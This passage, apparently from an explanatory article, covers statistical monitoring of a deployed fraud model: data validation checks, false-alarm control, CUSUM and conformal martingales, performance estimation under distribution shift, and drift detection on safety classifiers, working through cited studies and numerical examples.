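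Tu and colleagues tested their system on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's data pipelines, each with 60 past batches. To measure false alarms, they gave it the real next batch. To measure misses, they replaced that batch with a similar column from elsewhere in the company. They report that the system outperformed more than 20 other methods, including a nearest-neighbour method like the one in the Meta study. Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation raised few false alarms but missed many changes. Both tools raised many false alarms in the PrismaDV experiments, but those experiments also counted alarms about real errors as false if the errors did no harm.

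This study is far larger than Meta's, with 100,000 individual tests, but it measures something different. The replaced columns were not real faults, and nobody checked whether they would have harmed a model. The researchers inspected a sample of the original batches and assumed that the batches were clean. In a second experiment, they added ten common types of error. The system had used the same types to choose its checks, which gave it an advantage over the other methods.

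A newer method looks for combinations of values that don't belong together. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (Dong, Palpanas and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on clean data to compress each row and rebuild it. One of the paper's examples is a 30-year-old chef whose income type is "pensioner". Each value is possible, but the network should have trouble rebuilding the combination. A row counts as suspicious if its rebuilding error is larger than 95% of the errors on clean data, so about 5% of normal rows are suspicious. The method flags a batch if more than 6% of its rows are suspicious, a limit the researchers say performed well in their experiments.

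The right limit depends on the size of the batch. With 100 payments per batch, 23% of clean batches would exceed 6% by chance. With 100,000, clean batches would almost never exceed it, but a bug that made another 500 payments look suspicious would go undetected because it would raise the share to only 5.5%. Dong and colleagues' method also compares every batch with the same clean dataset. If that data came mostly from weekdays and 7% of normal weekend payments looked suspicious, the payment company would get an alarm every Saturday and Sunday unless it trained the network on more weekends or set a separate limit for them.

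## Controlling false alarms when checks run every day

Even if every day were alike, a team that tests its data daily would get false alarms by chance. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm on 5% of the days when nothing has changed. With 14 inputs and an independent test for each, the chance of no false alarms on such a day is 0.95^14, or 49%, so the team would get at least one on 51% of days, or about 15 days in 30. The fraud model has only four inputs, but four such tests would still give at least one false alarm on nearly 6 days in 30.

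Ordinary variation can cause false alarms in any check that compares two samples. Rules about impossible values don't have this problem, because ordinary variation doesn't produce an account age of -1.

### Correcting for many tests

With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 14 tests uses a level of 0.05/14, or 0.36%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that day to at most 5%, even if the inputs are related. That still allows false alarms on about 18 days a year. To limit the chance to 5% for a whole month, the team has to divide 0.05 by 14 × 30, or 420.

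Controlling false alarms also makes the tests miss more real changes. For example, they could miss a fault that moves the average of one input by three times its standard error (its typical sampling error).

| Level for each test | Chance of a false alarm with 14 inputs | Chance of detecting the fault that day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% a day | 85% |
| 0.36% | At most 5% a day | 53% |
| 0.012% | At most 5% a month | 20% |

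The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict when several inputs change together. The team sorts the 14 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.0036, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is below its limit and flags its input and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.013 and 0.03. The limits are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107, 0.0143 and 0.0179, so the procedure flags four inputs. Bonferroni would flag only one, and uncorrected tests would flag all five.

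In return, the team accepts that some of the flagged inputs haven't changed. If the tests are independent, the procedure keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below 5%. On a day when nothing has changed, every flag is false, so the chance of any flag is 5%, as with Bonferroni. If only one input has changed, its p-value usually has to fall below the same 0.36% limit that Bonferroni uses, so the procedure detects few single-input faults that Bonferroni would miss.

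Neither correction removes alarms about real but harmless differences. On a normal Saturday, 12.6% of hourly counts are above zero, compared with a weekly average of 10%. With 100,000 payments, that difference is 27 standard errors. Bonferroni raises the limit only from 2.0 to 2.9 standard errors, so the Saturday alarms continue.

### A simulated month of monitoring

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh measured false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on a table that lists income and 14 other facts for each of about 30,000 people. Each day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh ran each simulation five times and used a limit of 0.2 for PSI.

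| Rows in each day's batch | PSI above 0.2 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests | MMD | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 days | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Sampling error explains the PSI result for batches of 50 rows, but not all of the other results. With batches of 100, at least one input's PSI exceeded 0.2 on 29 days in 30. Chance alone would cause this on about 7 days in 30 if the 14 inputs were independent and each had ten equally full bins. Rare categories that are empty in a small batch probably account for part of the difference.

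The figures in the other columns are harder to believe. Fourteen Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests at the 5% level should give false alarms on about 15 days if they are independent, and even one test should give them on 1.5 days. Singh reports 0.2 to 0.4. The test gives fewer false alarms when many values are tied, as they are for sex or marital status, and the software may already have corrected for multiple tests, but Singh doesn't explain the gap.

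Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the results in the paper's tables are identical with and without the correction for every test and batch size. The paper gives the corrected significance level as about 0.007, which is 0.05 divided by 7 instead of 14. Its table of detection rates includes no corrected tests, so the study provides no evidence about how the correction affects detection.

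That table does show how long detection takes. Singh gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days, using batches of 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests took an average of 2 days to raise an alarm when the final increase was 20 years, and 7.4 days when it was 5 years. MMD never detected the change, probably because it compared all 14 inputs at once and only one had changed.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

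Separate daily tests ignore the evidence from earlier days, so they are slow to detect a small fault that persists. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total. Each day, the team measures how many standard deviations *z* an input is from its normal value for that weekday, in the direction of the suspected fault. It subtracts an allowance *k* and adds the result to the total *C*, which can't fall below zero:

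*C*today = max(0, *C*yesterday + *z* − *k*)

The team investigates when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. Suppose *k* is 0.5, *h* is 5, and seven days have *z* values of 1.2, 0.3, 1.9, 1.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.7. *C* is then 0.7, 0.5, 1.9, 2.8, 3.2, 4.3 and 5.5, so it exceeds *h* on the seventh day, although no single day was even two standard deviations from normal.

If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm after about 940 days on average. A test that checks each day's value separately would need a limit of 3.07 standard deviations to match that. If a fault then moves the input by one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 10 days to detect it and the daily test takes about 52. The daily test is faster for a fault of four standard deviations, usually raising an alarm on the first day, while CUSUM usually does so on the second.

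*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors by their average run length and expected detection delay. The average run length is the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. The expected detection delay is the average time between a change and the alarm.

A monitor with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. If its first false alarm came on day 1 half the time and on day 1,879 the other half, its average run length would also be 940 days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) note in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that any monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

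### Betting against "no change"

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that daily tests can't limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm, a limit that some teams want. If a test at the 5% level runs every day for a year, the chance that it never raises a false alarm is 0.95^365, or about 7 in a billion.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. It works like the return on a fair bet. For example, a bettor might start with one euro and bet every day that the data has changed. Each bet triples the money if that day's p-value is below 0.2 and halves it otherwise. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average return is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the bettor can't expect to make money from ordinary variation.

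| Day | p-value | The bet multiplies the money by | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | €0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3 | €1.50 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 3 | €4.50 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.5 | €2.25 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 3 | €6.75 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 3 | €20.25 |

Under Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α euros is at most α if nothing has changed. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20 euros, so the monitor raises an alarm on the sixth day. If a bettor who stops on reaching 20 euros got there more than 5% of the time, the average result would be more than 20 × 0.05, or 1 euro, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% covers the whole life of the monitor instead of a single day, so the team can look at the total as often as it likes.

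This bet usually loses money while nothing changes, which makes it slower to detect a later change. A bettor who starts with one euro typically has far less than a trillionth of a euro after 100 days without a change. If a fault then makes the p-value fall below 0.2 on 60% of days, this bettor would need about 96 more days to reach 20 euros, while someone who started with one euro on the day of the fault would need about 8. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that with standard methods of this kind, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

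The remedy is to start a new bet every day. Farran splits the original euro among these bets, and the one that starts on day *t* gets 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) euros. The stakes add up to one euro, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The bet that starts after 100 quiet days has a stake of about a hundredth of a cent and needs about 32 days to bring the total to 20 euros.

The team could instead give every new bet its own euro. The length of the quiet period would then not affect how fast the team detects the fault, but the total would grow by about a euro a day even without a change. A limit of 1,000 euros guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 days, and detecting the fault takes about 18 days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that a monitor of this type also limits early false alarms, so the chance of one in the first 30 days is at most 30/1,000, or 3%.

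### Conformal test martingales

These bets require p-values that are evenly spread between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed. Because nobody knows the true distribution of payments, a conformal test martingale uses ranks to get these p-values. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.) The team gives each payment a score, such as its amount, and ranks it among all the payments so far. If the payments are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, a new payment is equally likely to have any rank. Its p-value is its rank divided by the number of payments, with a small random adjustment.

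*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests a smoother bet than tripling or halving the money. This bet multiplies the money by (1 − λ*p*)/(1 − λ/2), where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.8, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.2.

Because every new payment joins the comparison data, the evidence of a change weakens over time. Suppose 1,000 normal payments are followed by payments that are all larger. The first larger payment takes the top rank. After 1,000 of them, half of the comparison data is large payments, so the next one could rank anywhere in the top half. After 9,000, it could rank anywhere in the top 90% and looks almost ordinary. If the change happened before monitoring began, all the payments are alike, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

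The team can avoid this by comparing every payment with the same fixed reference set, but the ranks are then no longer independent. Suppose the reference set is four payments of 10, 20, 40 and 80 euros. They create five intervals, and the first new payment has a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding 80 euros. If it does, large payments are probably more common than they seemed from the first four, and the chance for the next payment rises to 1 in 3. A bettor who could still bet at odds of 1 in 5 could make money even though nothing had changed.

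*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, September 2026) derives the correct odds. With *n* reference values, the chance that the *t*-th new value falls in a given interval is (1 + *N*)/(*n* + *t*), where *N* is the number of earlier new values in that interval. Kuang and Xia tested bets at these odds on an image classifier that began receiving damaged pictures, using the classifier's uncertainty about each picture as the score. The table gives the number of damaged pictures each method needed to detect 80% of the changes.

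| Clean pictures in the reference set | Kuang and Xia's main method | Growing reference set | Earlier method with a fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

A small reference set limits every method that makes this guarantee for all distributions. With 20 reference values, Kuang and Xia's formula gives at most a 72% chance of detecting a bell curve that has moved by half a standard deviation, no matter how long monitoring continues. With 1,000 values, the limit is practically 100%. Detection also depends on the choice of bet. Kuang and Xia's main method bets that scores have moved up or down, so it has almost no chance of detecting a distribution that has spread out equally in both directions. They propose a second bet for such changes and divide the money between the two.

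*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) combines a fixed reference set with restarts like the daily ones described above, but the method restarts after every observation. A small "tax" on each bet allows for errors in the reference set. When 8,000 clean pictures came before the damaged ones, the method typically needed 51 damaged pictures to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the earlier fixed-set method. The paper also proves that if a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change.

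All these methods reduce each case to a score the team chooses beforehand. Zhou and colleagues instead change what the monitor measures as data arrives, for example by prompting a language model to suggest how recent texts differ from older ones. They tested this on three datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe, which writes up doctors' conversations with patients. Their monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms. The false-alarm guarantee is only approximate when the reference set is small, although 30 examples were enough in their experiments.

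### Forecast streams that kept raising alarms

The proofs all assume that the data is exchangeable or independent when nothing has changed. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a conformal test martingale on real data. The tests used three large forecasting models and five series of measurements, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. A filter corrected the forecasts as the true values arrived, and the martingale monitored the filter's errors. An alarm made the filter adapt faster.

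Three versions of the monitor and three repetitions of each combination brought the total to 135 runs. At the 5% level, no more than about 7 of them should have raised a false alarm. All 135 raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 each.

Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real electricity use and traffic change, and Han and Qu don't assume that their series were stable. Their control experiments are therefore more informative. When they gave the monitor independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the software itself worked. When they ran the whole system, including the filter, on artificial data that contained no change, it raised alarms in all 60 runs.

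The filter's adjustments probably made its errors depend on earlier ones. The forecasts added to this dependence, since each covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next. CUSUM-type bets also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a limit of 100,000. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the same difficulty, which arises whenever a monitor checks scores from a system that is still learning.

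The alarms also made errors worse. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the filter adapting too fast, and with one forecasting model the peak error was 12 times as high as without the monitor. With the other two models, the filter's errors grew out of control in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the problem to an automatic reset that followed each alarm. A payment company that retrained its fraud model after every alarm would run a similar risk.

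### Safety classifiers on mixed traffic

A team that can't rely on these assumptions can set its alarm limit by experiment. Leong (2026) did this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* for four classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. The monitor computed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and the first 100 or 200. Leong ran it on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the alarm limit at the 97th percentile of those 50 distances.

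In the main test, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). The test covered every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes, with 20 repetitions of each, for a total of 800 runs. The monitor raised an alarm in all of them. In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm came after the change began and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the monitor detected the change after about 40 prompts on average.

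The false alarm rate on streams of 500 harmless prompts ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A service that receives 100,000 prompts a day would check 200 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about four false alarms a day. The true rates could be higher, because Leong used some of the same prompts to set the limits and to test them. The changes were easy to detect, since most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless.

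The most useful experiment for a deployed system used only prompts that one of the classifiers had scored as safe, but drew them from several sources, including ordinary conversations, computer code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. When Leong set the limit again using a sample of this mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. The experiment covered only one classifier and 3,768 prompts, but a limit for payments data based on a quiet week in March will probably be too strict in December for the same reason.

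Leong also compared the monitor with CUSUM in simulations where only some of the prompts changed. When 12% changed, CUSUM detected the change after 88 prompts, while the monitor's sliding window took 1,421 prompts and detected it in only 55% of streams. When 4% changed, CUSUM needed about 930 prompts. The simulations gave CUSUM an advantage because it started exactly when the change did and the scores followed a simple bell curve. On the mixed traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was near 100% in one experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

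A martingale kept false alarms at or below 1% for all four classifiers without separate tuning, but it missed many changes. With Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, it detected 13% of changes that affected a fifth of the prompts, while the sliding window detected 97%.

### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

The 5% limit on false alarms from Ville's inequality covers one monitor until its first alarm. If the team resets the monitor and continues, a new 5% limit applies from then on. If 14 independent inputs each have a monitor, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 51%. This is the same figure as for 14 daily tests, but it covers the monitors' whole life. To restore the 5% limit, the team can average the 14 amounts of money and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20 euros, which works even if the inputs are related. A fault in a single input then takes longer to detect, because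 the money on that input has to grow from one euro to about 280.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as "no change". For payments, exchangeability would require Saturdays to be like Tuesdays. Suppose the fraud team bets on individual payments, and 10% of those in its reference data have an hourly count above zero, which is the weekly average. A well-chosen bet then reaches 20 euros after about 860 Saturday payments, or around 12 minutes. Comparing Saturdays only with other Saturdays can still lead to a false alarm. If the reference Saturdays average 12.6% and today's share is a normal 12.9%, the bet reaches 20 euros after about 73,000 payments, so the alarm comes the same evening.

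The team would do better to bet once a day, using the rank of the day's share among those of earlier Saturdays. That treats ordinary differences between Saturdays as "no change", although holidays and trends can still break the assumption. The team should then count how often the complete system raises alarms on clean data, as Han and Qu advise. Replaying a year of payments without known faults would give a more relevant false alarm rate than the proof, provided the team didn't use the same year to choose its limits.

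Limiting false alarms does not guarantee that a monitor will detect the changes that matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated changes in outcome frequencies that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Even when monitoring began before the change, only a small fraction of the conformal test martingales detected it.

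## Judging whether a detected change harms the model

An alarm can be correct even when the change it detects is harmless. If a phone maker renames its devices, half the values in the "device type" column may change overnight, but the fraud model's scores stay the same because it doesn't use that column. A much smaller change can do harm if the model relies heavily on the input. When the accounts team corrected account ages by ten days, the share of "new" accounts moved by only 2.5 points, but the model caught less fraud.

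In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added random noise to three of 52 monitored inputs in a public dataset of 590,540 online payments. In the first month with noise, a measure of input stability fell from 0.95 to its minimum of 0. The model's F1 score for detecting fraud was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. By the fifth month, the noise was almost seven times as strong, and F1 was 0.123 with it and 0.142 without it.

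Concept drift can do far more harm without changing the inputs. Suppose thieves switch to small payments from old accounts, and on the same day honest customers happen to make 120 more payments of the kind the model holds up and 120 fewer of the rest. The number of payments with each combination of input values then stays the same.

| Per 100,000 payments | Payments | Frauds before | Frauds after |
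|---|---|---|---|
| Held up by the model | 1,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Let through | 99,000 | 40 | 160 |

The model used to catch 80% of frauds and now catches 20%. Its inputs and scores have exactly the same distributions as before, so no test that uses only inputs and scores can detect the change, however much data the company has.

### Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

Since chargebacks take months, the team may want to estimate the model's current performance from today's inputs and older payments with known outcomes. To do this, the team must assume something about the change.

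**Reweighting** assumes a covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays the same. The team counts each reference payment more or less heavily until the reference data has the same mix as today's. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives the formula:

estimated error rate = average over reference payments of [*p*today(*x*)/*p*ref(*x*)] × (1 if the model was wrong, 0 if it was right)

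During the advertising campaign, new accounts rose from 10% to 40% of payments, so each reference payment from a new account gets a weight of 4 and every other reference payment gets a weight of 60/90, or 2/3. Per 100,000 payments, the reference data has 100 mistakes on new accounts and 90 on the rest. The estimate is 100 × 4 + 90 × 2/3, or 460 mistakes, which is correct.

When the model uses many inputs, the team can get the weights from a classifier trained to tell old payments from new ones, using equal numbers of both. If the classifier gives a reference payment an 80% chance of being new, that payment gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Reweighting can't help with payments in zloty, because the reference data has none. If it had only ten, the estimate for that currency would depend on ten outcomes.

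**Confidence-based estimation** assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 16% of payments with a score of 16% are fraudulent. If the 1,000 payments held up have an average score of 16%, the team expects 160 frauds among them. If the other 99,000 average 0.04%, the team expects about 40 more, so it estimates that the model catches 80% of frauds. In the concept drift example, the scores don't change, so the estimate stays at 80% even though the model catches only 20%.

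Calibration can also fail when only the inputs change (covariate shift), and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on their original data often give unreliable confidence in this case. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes a simpler way to estimate accuracy from confidence, which assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence. If accuracy was 95% on reference data and average confidence drops from 96% to 91%, the estimate is 90%. The estimate holds up if the model is always slightly overconfident by the same amount, but it is too high if the model becomes more overconfident after the change.

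**Optimal transport** assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not. It pairs today's payments with reference payments in the way that minimizes the total distance between partners, then assigns each of today's payments its partner's outcome. If a bug halves every amount, the method still pairs today's largest payment with the largest reference payment, and the assigned outcomes are roughly right. But it uses every reference payment equally often, so it always estimates the old fraud rate. After the card leak, it would estimate 200 frauds per 100,000 payments when there were 1,000.

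Other methods relax these assumptions a little. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), for instance, allows the outcome frequencies and a few inputs to change together. But every method needs some assumptions, because the data in the concept drift example look the same as data from a day when nothing changed.

### Reproducing both causes of a change

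To show the effect of a wrong assumption, Leest and colleagues estimated a model's F1 under three simulated changes. The model predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In the first change, less active users became more common. In the second, a failed join set the activity of a random half of the users to zero. The third combined the two. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 repetitions.

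| What changed | Assuming F1 is unchanged | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost perfect when users' behaviour changed, but it did worse after the failed join. Many users with a recorded zero were still active, so reweighting gave too much weight to reference users with no activity, who really had stopped listening and often left. Transport handled the failed join well, but when users really had become less active, it gave them the outcomes of more active users.

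When both changes happened together, the team would have done best to assume that nothing had changed. That assumption did better here than under either change alone, perhaps because the two effects on F1 partly cancelled out.

Leest and colleagues' solution is to reproduce both changes on labelled reference data. For the fraud model, it would work like this:

1. The team copies the reference payments and damages the copy in the same way as today's data. If the logs show that half of today's lookups failed, it sets the hourly count to zero for a random half of the payments.
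2. It reweights the copy to match today's mix of payments, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect, such as amount, currency and account age.
3. It runs the model on the damaged copy and compares the scores with the known outcomes, applying the weights.

The first step depends on the fault. If a table has stopped updating, the team retrieves the old version that the pipeline would have used. If a conversion has changed, the team uses today's data to learn how source values are now converted into recorded ones.

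The same method can estimate the benefit of a repair. The team reruns the test without the fault but keeps the weights and any other faults. If the model catches 120 of 200 frauds on the damaged copy and 160 after the team restores the counts, the repair would let it catch about 40 more frauds a day.

The researchers tested this on twelve public datasets with differing populations, and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. They added six kinds of fault, including missing values, stale tables and changed conversions. The table gives the average error in estimated F1 for missing values, with F1 scored out of 100.

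| Method | Twelve public datasets | Subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming F1 is unchanged | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Reweighting | 4.0 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Optimal transport | 12.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 |
| Reproducing both changes | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The combined method usually had the lowest error across faults and performance measures, though the loans were one exception. An error of 6.8 points on subscriptions could still hide a serious decline. Accounting for the changed population made the estimates of repair benefits more accurate for every combination of dataset, fault type and performance measure.

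A simulation of twelve weeks of monitoring the subscription model showed how this could guide repairs. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have improved the model only a little, while correcting a table of payment methods would have improved it the most. In week 9, correcting the units of some money amounts was the best repair, though a test that ignored the change in population would have rated it as slightly harmful. In week 12, refreshing a stale activity table would have lowered F1.

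The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving almost doubled from the week before. The drop would have happened even without the added faults, and Leest and colleagues don't know its cause. Reweighting can reproduce a different mix of users, but not a change in how likely similar users are to leave.

All the faults in the study were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that engineers had correctly identified every one. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates got worse as more of the faults were left unidentified, but they remained useful. The researchers did not test what happens when engineers identify the wrong fault. To use the method, a company would also need logs of failed joins, the age of each table and the version of each calculation. The payment company could start recording these now, but it couldn't apply the method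 to faults that occurred before the records began.

### Changes in the model's explanations

Another way to ignore irrelevant changes is to monitor how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, and any input the model doesn't use always gets zero. If a payment's score is 9 points above average, the hourly count might contribute 6 points, account age 4 and amount −1.

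*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) computes each input's contribution to the model's predictions for old and new data, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets of contributions apart. In one example, an input unrelated to the outcome shifted by one standard deviation. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change in that input but found no change in the predictions or contributions. In another example, two inputs became correlated while their separate distributions stayed the same. Tests on the inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on the contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

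A change in contributions doesn't necessarily harm the model, though. Mougan and colleagues also consider a model that correctly predicts an outcome by adding two inputs. At first one input ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and then the inputs swap ranges. Their contributions change completely, but the model's predictions are still correct.

The method can't detect concept drift either, as the researchers acknowledge, because it calculates contributions from the model and its inputs without using outcomes. It is probably most useful for deciding which alerts to investigate first, since an alert about an input that contributes almost nothing to the scores can wait.

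### Evidence while outcomes are pending

Solozobov lists seven kinds of evidence a company can use before it knows the outcomes.

| Evidence | Example for the fraud model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | The average score rises | Fraud that looks like ordinary payments |
| Distribution of inputs | New accounts become more common | Any change in fraud that leaves the inputs alone |
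| The model's uncertainty | More scores fall near the cutoff | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | A second fraud model gives different scores | Changes that mislead both models |
| Daily operations | Complaints or manual reviews increase | Recent changes, since these signs take days or weeks |
| Early outcomes | Customers report frauds within a week | Frauds that customers report late |
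| Substitute labels | A card network sends alerts | Fraud that the network doesn't recognise |

The first three are the easiest to collect but provide the weakest evidence about concept drift. Solozobov rates the last four as moderately useful for it, but these ratings are a judgement, and the experiments tested only the first three.

In those experiments, the three methods detected added noise in all five monthly periods, including the first, when the noise hadn't hurt the model. They detected no change in any of the five periods in which Solozobov changed only the outcomes, by relabelling frauds as honest payments until the fraud rate fell to 0.2%. They could not have detected this change, because the inputs and scores were the same as in the unchanged data.

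Relabelling frauds is also an imperfect simulation of thieves changing their methods. If Solozobov chose the relabelled frauds at random, the model still caught about the same share of the remaining ones. F1 fell to 0.008 mainly because so few of the payments it flagged were still labelled as fraud.

Early outcomes deserve particular attention at the payment company because they are real labels. Suppose customers normally report 30% of frauds within a week. If they report 60 frauds from last Monday's payments by this Monday, the team can estimate a total of 200. But if a new button in the app raises the share reported within a week to 45%, the same 200 frauds produce 90 early reports, and the team wrongly estimates 300. The team therefore has to keep checking the 30% figure against older payments whose outcomes are complete.

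Solozobov also combines the evidence into a score for whether a company knows enough to rely on its monitoring. Even with no change in the data, the score dropped below its minimum after about 32 days, so Solozobov suggests checking true outcomes at least every 30 days. The 30-day interval is not a general rule, because it follows largely from an assumption that labels lose about 2% of their value a day and from a test model that was weak to begin with.

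### Monitoring the error rate with late or few labels

Once some outcomes are available, the team can monitor the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, count a change as harmful only if it raises the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Their monitor calculates an upper limit for the error rate on reference data and a lower limit for the rate in production, and raises an alarm when

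lower limit in production > upper limit on reference data + tolerance.

The lower limit stays valid no matter how often the team checks it, for the same reason that the bets behind e-values do. The method therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without assuming what kind of shift has occurred.

Suppose the reference error rate is 10%, measured on 1,000 cases, and the tolerance is 5 points. In the researchers' simulations, 1,000 reference cases added about 2.5 points of uncertainty, so the monitor would raise an alarm only if its lower limit for the current error rate exceeded 17.5%. A true rate of 16% would exceed the tolerance but probably never trigger an alarm. A larger reference sample would bring the alarm threshold closer to 15%.

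In a test on damaged pictures of handwritten digits, moving the digit was the only kind of damage that consistently harmed the model, although it is arguably the mildest kind to a person. With photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change would also have flagged the harmless kinds as problems.

When the data keeps changing, the monitor tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late change. If the error rate jumped from 10% to 30% after 100 days, the average would take another 60 days to reach 17.5%. Starting a new test every day avoids this problem but guarantees only a minimum average time before a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a method that detects larger increases in error sooner.

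Late labels delay the alarm by at least as long as they take to arrive. They can also bias the error rate. Customers report frauds but not honest payments, so if the team counts only reported cases, nearly all of them will be frauds. The team should wait until a day's outcomes are nearly complete before calculating its error rate, or investigate a random sample of payments.

Only about two in a thousand payments are fraudulent, so a random sample must be large to show how much fraud the model misses. The team can learn more by investigating payments that score just below the cutoff at a higher rate than the rest, then weighting the results to correct for this. Results from the payments that the model holds up take less work to get, but they are ambiguous. If the number of confirmed frauds among them falls from 160 a day to 120, either the model is missing more fraud or thieves are attempting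 less.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by having a second model guess the rest. Suppose the guesses put the deployed model's error rate at 12% on the unlabelled cases and 13% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 15%. The method adds the 2-point difference to the 12%, giving a corrected estimate of 14%. A poor second model doesn't bias this estimate, but a good one makes it more precise.

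In an experiment on images that gradually got noisier, each step supplied one labelled image and fifteen unlabelled ones. The true error passed the allowed limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the combined method and the labels-only monitor raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively.

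The gains of 40 and 30 steps are modest. The monitors also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a team that wanted 5% would have to wait longer.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) goes further and replaces all the true errors with estimates, using a calibrated threshold to control false alarms. Its experiments on real datasets covered changes in inputs, in outcome frequencies and over time. Zhang and colleagues object that methods without labels depend on assumptions that are difficult to check. This objection is strong for fraud, because thieves try to make the model's errors hard to predict.

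### Choosing a response

The best response depends on the cause of the change, the estimated harm and how much the team trusts that estimate. The table applies these criteria to the fraud model. The company tolerates up to 250 mistakes per 100,000 payments from this model.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Half the lookups fail, and repairing them would catch 40 more frauds a day | Repair them first, and hold back retraining until the counts are right |
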